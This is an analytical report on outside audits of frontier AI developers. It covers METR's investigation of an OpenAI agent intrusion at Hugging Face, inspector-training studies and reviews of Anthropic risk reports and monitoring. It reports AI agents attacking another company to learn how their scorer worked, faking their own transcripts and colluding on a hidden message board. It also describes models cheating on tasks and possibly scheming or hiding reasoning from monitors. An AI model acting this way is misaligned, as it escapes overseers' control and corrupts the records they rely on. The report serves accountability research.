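Tests can still be useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal.

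### Logs, training data and earlier versions

Logs of real use are valuable partly because nobody has to invent a realistic scenario. They show what a model did with real tools on real work, including in situations that no tester thought of. But they can be incomplete, and they rarely show why a model behaves as it does. To find out why, an auditor needs the training data and the scores used to reward the model's behaviour.

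Testing earlier versions of a model can help an auditor find when in training a problem began. Suppose a developer has saved 64 versions during training, and the last one hides its mistakes from users. The auditor can test a version from the middle. If it also hides mistakes, the behaviour began in the first half of training; otherwise, it began in the second. Each test halves the range, so six rounds are enough to find the first version with the behaviour. The auditor can then examine what changed in training just before that version. This works best if the behaviour appears suddenly and then persists. If it grows slowly, the auditor will need to test each version many times to distinguish a real change from chance.

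This adds to Apollo Research's case against testing only finished models, because outsiders who never see the earlier versions can't compare them with the final one to look for the cause of a problem.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used several of these methods. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the cybersecurity test contributed to their behaviour.

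OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

They first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total.

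| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | They found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They reconstructed the main events and discovered that agents had faked parts of their own records |

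OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested how complete this set was by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced 6. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, and OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%. Allowing for agents that the search missed, the set probably held about 30% of the relevant activity.

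The investigators therefore had unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but still lacked most of the evidence. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators identified the likely author of 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages. METR concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, although the sample alone is also consistent with a figure slightly below 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR thinks the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

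Some agents had learned to fake records by running one command while the transcript showed another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to consider whether the agents have altered the evidence, in addition to the more familiar risk that managers have falsified documents. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other security-critical systems.

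### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read all this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If they averaged only one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

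These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check samples, but the messages were hard to understand out of context and the agents' reports were often confusing. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%.

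GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deceptive behaviour seem more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Repeating the most important searches with a different developer's model would have been a useful check.

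The investigators tested some of their tools. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so they estimated the times from clues such as the dates that agents saw on web pages. To check this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A reader can therefore trust the general order of events more than the timing of any single action.

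The investigators ran 12 automated searches of the full set of transcripts for particular behaviours, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis for three of them, including one about agents evading security checks. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The investigators describe their answers as preliminary.

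### Why did the agents attack?

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, rather than trying to steal the answers to their test. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to generate the expected answers themselves, which is good evidence that they weren't after the answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

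METR's explanation fits both what the agents wrote and what they did. A more direct test would be to run the agents again after telling them that nobody would check how they got their answers. If they no longer tried to learn about the scorer, that would support the explanation. But OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and the investigators couldn't query it.

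Even if METR is right about the motive, the motive doesn't explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that would attack another company to pass a test. The agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they followed requests from others on the message board. The investigators couldn't pursue this because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would work.

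In July, METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation to determine whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Such an investigation of the break-in would need to start with older records. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, but almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later.

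## What must auditors know, and does training help them?

METR's investigators found how many transcripts were missing at OpenAI because they thought to test whether the set was complete. The test used messages they already had, so it required skill but no further access.

### Five kinds of knowledge

An audit of a frontier developer requires at least five kinds of knowledge. For example, if a company claimed that its model, with safeguards on, can't meaningfully help a novice make a dangerous virus, people with different backgrounds would find different faults in the claim.

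| Knowledge | What someone who has it might notice |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The model recognised the test and gave worse answers than it could have |
| Security | Rewording a request gets it past the filter |
| Biology | The questions test textbook facts, but novices usually fail at practical steps |
| Investigating organisations | A sales team had the filter switched off for one large customer |
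| Audit practice | The tests covered one version of the model, and the draft conclusion covers all of them |

Anthropic puts expertise first among its four requirements for outside evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It wants them to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Experts in other fields, such as virology, may not have this knowledge of model evaluation.

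Audit practice is the easiest of the five to overlook. It includes choosing a sample, keeping notes that let another team repeat the work, and declining to give a conclusion the evidence can't support, as the auditors in Karachi should have done.

Hardly anyone could keep up with research in all five areas, so the knowledge has to be spread across a team. The mix of specialties also matters more than the number of auditors. Suppose a company's serious defects are spread evenly over the five areas, and each auditor, searching independently, finds 80% of the defects in their own area and 10% of those elsewhere. One auditor then finds 24% of the total. Five security specialists find nearly all the security defects but only 41% of those in each other area, or 53% overall. A team with one specialist from each area finds 87%. The 53% figure is probably too high, because people with the same training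 tend to miss the same defects. If all five specialists missed exactly the same ones, they would find only 24%, the same as a single auditor.

The members also have to work together, because five people writing separate chapters would miss tests that combine their knowledge. For example, if the biologist knows the laboratory step where most novices fail, the evaluator can build a test around that step, and the security specialist can try to get past the filter to obtain help with it.

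Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They accept that one organisation may not have all of it, and suggest subcontracting or consortia. That is sensible, but somebody still has to know enough about every part of the audit to notice when no subcontractor has covered a question.

### What training changed in factory audits

The best evidence on whether training helps comes from other industries. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest factory-auditing companies carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and shared its records on condition of anonymity. Its auditors checked for the same list of violations, from child labour to blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

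Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory by different teams. This removes the effect of factory traits that don't change, such as industry. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, and whether the audit was the factory's first, second or later.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
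| At least one member has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team has trained in a certification standard such as SA8000 | No clear difference |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| Women and men, compared with all men | 7% more |
| A member has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

The courses that made a difference taught practical skills, such as how to interpret a country's labour law and how to spot falsified payroll records. The effect was modest. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The study weighted all violations equally, so the extra one could be as serious as child labour or as minor as an unmarked aisle.

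Experience also helped, but each additional year helped less. By the study's rounded estimates, an auditor's first year at the company raised the count by about 7%, and the sixth by about 3%. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques on the job, such as how to detect child labour at a factory that has sent the children home for the day.

The differences between male and female auditors may come from whom workers trust. The factories tended to have mostly female workers and male managers, and auditors said the workers spoke more openly to female auditors. The study can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, a developer's junior engineers might also tell some auditors things they wouldn't tell others.

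### Is this more than a correlation?

The auditing company didn't choose at random which auditors to train. It might also have sent its best auditors to the worst factories, which would make training look more useful than it is. Short and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for one qualified lead auditor. They also repeated the analysis using the average training and experience of auditors in the local office, and the results were statistically indistinguishable.

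Conscientious people may both take more courses and search more carefully, and this explanation is harder to rule out. If it is correct, sending a careless auditor on seven courses would achieve less than the study suggests.

The outcome is also a count of recorded violations. Nobody knew how many each factory really had, so the study can't give a detection rate. An inexperienced auditor may write up everything, while a veteran may notice a trivial breach and not record it. Comparing teams at the same factory makes it likely that the better-trained ones found more, but it doesn't show how many violations they still missed.

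Having the factory pay lowered the count by about as much as four training courses raised it. In this industry, neither competence nor independence mattered so much that the other could be ignored.

### Drug inspectors and their courses

Training doesn't always increase the number of findings. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) found that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors differed considerably, partly because of their training and experience.

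These figures come from an earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, and the published ones may differ. The draft covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. The outcome was whether an inspection ended in the FDA's most serious rating, which leads to a recall, a warning letter or some other sanction. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to give that rating. Those who had taken a course on manufacturing active ingredients were about 33 points less likely to give it. A course on inspections before a drug's approval lowered the chance by about 22 points, though the evidence for that effect was weaker.

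These effects are so large that their directions are probably more reliable than their sizes, but even the directions are hard to interpret. A course on how ingredient makers work might prevent false alarms by teaching inspectors which oddities are harmless. It might also teach them to see the plant as its managers do. The draft's results can't show which explanation is right because nobody knew which plants deserved the rating.

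Recent practice had a clearer effect. Compared with an investigator who had done 5 inspections in the past year, one who had done 10 was 20 percentage points more likely to give the serious rating, and one who had done 15 was 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that generally made no difference. Macher and colleagues suggest this is because investigators forget. If skill fades that quickly in drug manufacturing, where a process can stay the same for years, an AI auditor's qualification from two years ago may be worth little.

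This study also provides stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because the FDA tries to vary which investigator visits which plant, and the analysis controlled for lasting differences among the most active investigators and among the most often inspected plants. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because the courses were not assigned at random.

The strictest investigator in the draft was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to give the serious rating. Manufacturers and investigators told the researchers that such differences made companies reluctant to improve their processes. A company that has changed nothing can point out that the last investigator approved its plant. A developer could likewise keep a mediocre monitor because the last auditor accepted it and the next one might not accept its replacement.

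### When the same inspector comes back

Testing whether inspectors notice what matters requires comparing their findings with what happens later. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) makes this comparison for medical devices. The data cover seven years and include 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

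Inspection results predicted recalls. This is better evidence of competence than a count of violations, because the inspector doesn't decide whether a device later fails. But the results became unreliable predictors as the same investigator returned to the same plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less certain because it is based on only 171 third visits.

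One explanation is that investigators stop looking closely at a plant they know. Another, suggested by Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers, is that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards. The FDA may also have sent the same investigators back to the riskiest plants. The study's online appendix partly supports this last explanation, since investigators were more likely to return to plants whose devices needed the FDA's strictest form of approval. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for this and for differences between individual investigators. They found no sign that returning investigators gave the most serious rating less often, so simple leniency doesn't seem to explain the result.

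In the appendix, Ball and colleagues separated repeat visits in which the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection from those in which someone else had inspected it in between. Each extra back-to-back visit was associated with a risk of recall about 22% higher, while each extra visit after a colleague's inspection was associated with a risk about 40% lower. Only 423 visits were of the second kind, and the FDA didn't assign them at random. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing a plant well may be an advantage if someone else inspects it too.

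INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, at a cost of $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls, which the study makes plausible but does not prove.

Constant rotation would also slow AI auditors down, because a new team may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems fit together. Two teams could instead alternate between two developers, so that each team kept its knowledge of both. But Clubic reports that Anthropic already withholds its models' architecture from outside evaluators by default, because those evaluators may also work for other companies. Alternating teams between rivals would add to that concern.

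### How professions test competence

Established professions rely on four main checks. An examination shows that a candidate knew the rules on one day. Supervised practice lets an experienced colleague watch the candidate apply them. Accreditation usually applies to the organisation and confirms that it has suitable staff and procedures. A re-inspection checks whether finished work was good enough.

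The factory study gives some reason to doubt the value of formal qualifications, since neither graduate degrees nor training in a particular standard made a clear difference. But nearly all of the company's auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show how auditors with no higher education would perform. Accreditation also fails if an accredited firm hands the work to an unaccredited one, as RINA did in Karachi.

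Financial auditing uses all four checks. American accountants pass examinations and work under supervision before they get a licence. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Its inspectors select finished audits, read the auditors' working papers and question the team. They have repeatedly found that auditors signed opinions without enough evidence, including at some of the largest firms, even though the firms were registered and licensed accountants led the work.

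An audit is deficient if the auditor didn't do enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, even if they were. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the share they find deficient is a poor estimate for the whole profession. Suppose 30% of risky audits and 10% of ordinary ones are deficient. If 80 of the 100 audits inspected are risky, inspectors will find that 26% are deficient. If only 20% of all audits are risky, the true rate is 14%.

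Even so, of the four checks, only re-inspection shows outsiders that some auditors who passed their examinations later signed opinions they couldn't support.

### Credentials for AI auditors

Credentials for AI auditors are at an early stage. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and processes a company uses to control its AI work. A certifier that meets the standard should have staff who understand such systems. That knowledge would help them check a claim about who approves a release, but it would help much less in checking whether a model hides its mistakes.

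Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditing, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialties. A small group of biologists could earn an endorsement for biological risks without showing that it can break into a computer network. This fits the evidence from factories and drug plants, where specific training changed auditors' findings.

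Their "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the nonprofit could adapt as fast as the private sector. Speed is important because a test of whether auditors can detect older kinds of deception would soon become a poor measure of their skill.

For now, developers mostly judge auditors' competence themselves. Anthropic sets its own requirements for expertise and chooses evaluators it thinks meet them. It may well choose good ones, since it knows more about its models than any outside examiner does. But an insurer can't tell from the choice alone whether a team was the most capable available or merely capable enough.

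### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six members.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that employee-level access brings as much material as an employee receives. A small team that must read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests will leave a lot unread. He also thinks Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners works against it, because large banks get whole teams of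 resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

Suppose a developer produces 300 important internal documents in a month, 3 of which reveal a serious problem. If six auditors can study 60 of them, chosen at random, they have about a 49% chance of seeing at least one of the 3. With twelve auditors and 120 documents, the chance rises to about 79%. The size of the audit team therefore matters a good deal, but skilled auditors would improve on these odds by starting with the documents on last month's incidents, or with those from a team whose figures looked too good.

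The six members of METR's embedded team also can't consult their colleagues freely. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six must either have the knowledge they need among themselves or find it inside the company they are assessing.

Other assessors supply some of the missing expertise. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, will work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. Together with METR, they cover much of what a consortium would need.

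But Anthropic gives SecureBio and METR different levels of access. SecureBio's biologists are in the lowest of three tiers, which is for narrow investigations, while METR is in the highest. If a biological safeguard fails because of something in the training records, the people best placed to see the problem may not understand it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Letting a biologist join the METR team for a month might achieve more than a second report.

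If ten developers each wanted six embedded assessors, they would need 60 people with rare skills. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This would protect auditors' independence, but it would also keep some of the best candidates out of auditing for a few years.

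### Could credentials come too early?

There is a serious case against formal credentials at this stage, because methods for auditing AI are immature and an examination has to have right answers. Once people have paid for courses and passed, they have a reason to defend what they learned. An examination written in 2024 might have rewarded auditors for testing the finished model just before release, a practice that Apollo now considers inadequate. Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation but worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind changes in the industry.

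Credentials can also favour big firms. If a scheme costs an organisation $200,000 a year in fees and staff time, that is $20,000 per assessor for a nonprofit with 10 assessors and $200 for a consultancy with 1,000. The consultancy can also spare staff to sit on the committee that writes the rules. Small nonprofits do much of the best-known work on frontier models, so a scheme that drove them out could leave the field less skilled, even if more auditors held certificates.

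Not requiring credentials also has problems, because a developer can then hire any auditor it likes, and a well-known name may reassure customers more than an unknown team of specialists would. Large consultancies might do better under that arrangement than if auditors had to pass a demanding test.

Evidence from other fields gives little support to certifying auditors for attending lectures on a standard, and more support to certifying them for practical skills and recent work. An accreditation body could set up a mock developer with logs, staff to interview and a dozen hidden defects, and license teams according to what they find. Small groups could take the test at a subsidised price. Licences could lapse after a year, and in the meantime the body could re-examine a few of each team's real audits.

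Such a test would be expensive to build, and its designers would have to replace the defects regularly because candidates would tell others about them. It would also include only the kinds of defect its designers had thought of. In early 2026, for example, they might not have thought to include agents that fake their own transcripts.

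## What have outside assessments of frontier developers found and changed?

Until someone builds such a test, the best guide to what AI auditors can do is their short record at real developers. Most of the detailed public documents come from METR, and most of those concern Anthropic. Outsiders therefore know more about Anthropic's mistakes than about its rivals', but that doesn't mean Anthropic makes more.

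### A wrong answer on a checklist

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 examined nine ways a model could commit sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

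METR spent just under ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A small team read the unredacted draft, another Anthropic team's internal review of it, and samples of test data, and questioned staff in writing and in calls. The team also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. OpenAI had answered a similar checklist about GPT-5, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

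Some of the assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing "I'll hide this error", the model may stop writing such things but still hide errors. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

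This is the clearest public case of an outside assessment correcting a developer's claim. METR describes the correction, and Anthropic later published information on how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models. METR knew which assumption mattered and asked a specific question about it, and Anthropic's own staff then found the evidence.

METR had few ways to check the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written, but had managed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist. If one employee in five would have known about a false answer, a single interview had a 20% chance of exposing it, and five would have raised that to about 67%. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for newer models.

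An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's argument. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped. An issue could be dropped because Anthropic supplied evidence, narrowed a claim or cleared up a misunderstanding. The lower count therefore suggests that the argument improved, but it is only weak evidence about whether the models became safer.

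METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, both before and after weighing the remaining issues. One was that Opus 4 might learn to recognise tests without ever writing that it had. METR worried less about this because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker as new models become more capable.

### Right conclusion, weak evidence

In March 2026 METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted report and asking more than two dozen questions about it. METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's behavioural tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model.

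The problem was more serious in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR and Anthropic worked on from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

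The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no usable answer.

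METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, although it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can still bias a survey, because it can correct people who gave a worrying answer after misreading the question but not those who misread it and gave a reassuring one.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. A customer who heard only that METR agreed would judge the risk correctly but overestimate how well Anthropic had supported its conclusion.

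METR wrote two versions of this review. In the updated one, METR assumes that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey and add "modest" to its report's description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version, in which it assesses the report as Anthropic first presented it. This is good practice because an outsider who sees only the corrected document can't tell what the assessment changed.

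METR also objected that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out AI that can do all of a researcher's job. Even without that ability, AI might run the experiments and write the code while people choose the direction, and so speed up AI development enough to be dangerous.

### Two years of progress in one

METR got the chance to measure that speed-up later in 2026. Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before then, it planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

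METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, assessing whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It had test scores for unreleased models, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with researchers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown, group says* that METR called this access to internal data "unprecedented".

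METR's best guess was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

These numbers don't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times from test scores alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speedup or only AI's share. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times.

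Anthropic stated in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, 80,000 Hours reports. If Anthropic had a similar figure in August, its statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to the threshold. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since METR's estimate is for October and the August report covers events only up to 15 July, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

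The philosopher Toby Ord read the test scores differently. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other reasons, which Anthropic had redacted. He may well be right, but Ord has no way to examine them. Anthropic had also redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

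Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious because explaining the speed-up publicly could add to the risk METR was investigating.

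Soon afterwards, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its threshold, according to 80,000 Hours. This is an important change of position, but it's unclear how much METR contributed to it. Anthropic based the statement partly on what it expected from its next models, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the company might have reached the same view without an outside assessment. When 80,000 Hours reported on the filing, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications, and the statement had not yet led to a visible decision.

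### Testing the monitors

METR has also examined whether developers would notice if their own AI agents misbehaved. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies control them, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

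According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that agents at all four companies could start small unauthorised deployments, but that current models would struggle to expand them and keep them hidden. As part of this work, David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. He found weaknesses and noted that Anthropic had fixed one within a day.

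From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found weaknesses in its internal monitoring and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose the redactions. According to CNA, OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

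Checking repairs should take much less work than finding the weaknesses, because the assessor already knows what to try. The assessor also doesn't need to retest every repair. If a company reports ten repairs and two of them don't work, an assessor who retests three at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who retests five has a 78% chance. Even a few hours of retesting would have given readers more evidence than OpenAI's statement alone.

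### Is just before release too late?

Much other outside testing has covered a single new model shortly before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart, METR, Apollo and SecureBio have all done this, often with little time. Outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

These tests can find problems. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, detected many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. But their timing limits what they can achieve, and Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the fullest argument for starting earlier.

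Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming. A finished model could hide scheming from testers if it behaved well whenever someone might catch it and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict what it would otherwise do. If either condition fails, a good test can expose the model. A version from earlier in training may be less careful or easier to understand, so it may show openly what the finished model conceals.

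The developer's own repairs can make this worse. Engineers who see alarming reasoning during training might respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it after every warning selects for models that don't produce warnings, which could include models that have only learned to hide such reasoning. A test of the finished model can't distinguish these from models that have improved. Apollo therefore wants developers to record what they noticed during training and how they responded, and to show outsiders the record.

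Apollo is very uncertain whether covert behaviour is easier to detect during training, and such behaviour might be undetectable at every stage. Earlier testing also exposes more of a company's secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the training data used between two neighbouring versions of a model that behave very differently. Outsiders can do this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

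For incidents that happen during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, the argument doesn't depend on any theory about hidden goals. METR and Apollo both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, before its release. METR posted a summary of its evaluation on 26 June, weeks before the attack. Both groups may have correctly answered the questions they set out to test, but most of the agents in the attack used a different, internal model.

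Outsiders might not have caught the problem even if they had arrived earlier, because they would still have had to find the agents' unauthorised messages among an enormous number of training records and realise their significance.

The UK's AISI suggests testing at intervals, for example when a model beats the previous best during training, when a developer gives it significant new tools, or when outside research shows how to get better performance from it. This would cost less than constant supervision, but a trigger based on general benchmark scores could miss changes in behaviour that don't make the model more capable.

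### Who confirms the changes?

The evidence that these assessments changed anything varies a good deal in strength.

| Reported change | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic revised its claim about training pressure | METR, with related information from Anthropic |
| Anthropic would correct its survey result | METR, which expected the correction when it finished its review |
| Anthropic fixed a weakness in its monitoring | The METR researcher who tested the monitoring |
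| OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its production safeguards | OpenAI |
| Developers fixed problems that government testers found | Brundage and colleagues |
| Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold | Anthropic, in a filing described by 80,000 Hours |

The evidence is strongest for corrections to documents, because an outsider can compare two versions. These are also the easiest changes for a company to make. Fixing a safeguard reduces risk more, but readers have only OpenAI's word for its repairs, and the public evidence on Anthropic covers the repair of only one of several weaknesses.

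Hardly any public evidence shows that outside assessments have changed developers' decisions. None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports appears to have delayed a release or led the company to withdraw a model. The reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports could not have delayed that model's release, since they came out afterwards. An assessment may have influenced a decision in private, but customers and insurers can't give it credit for that.

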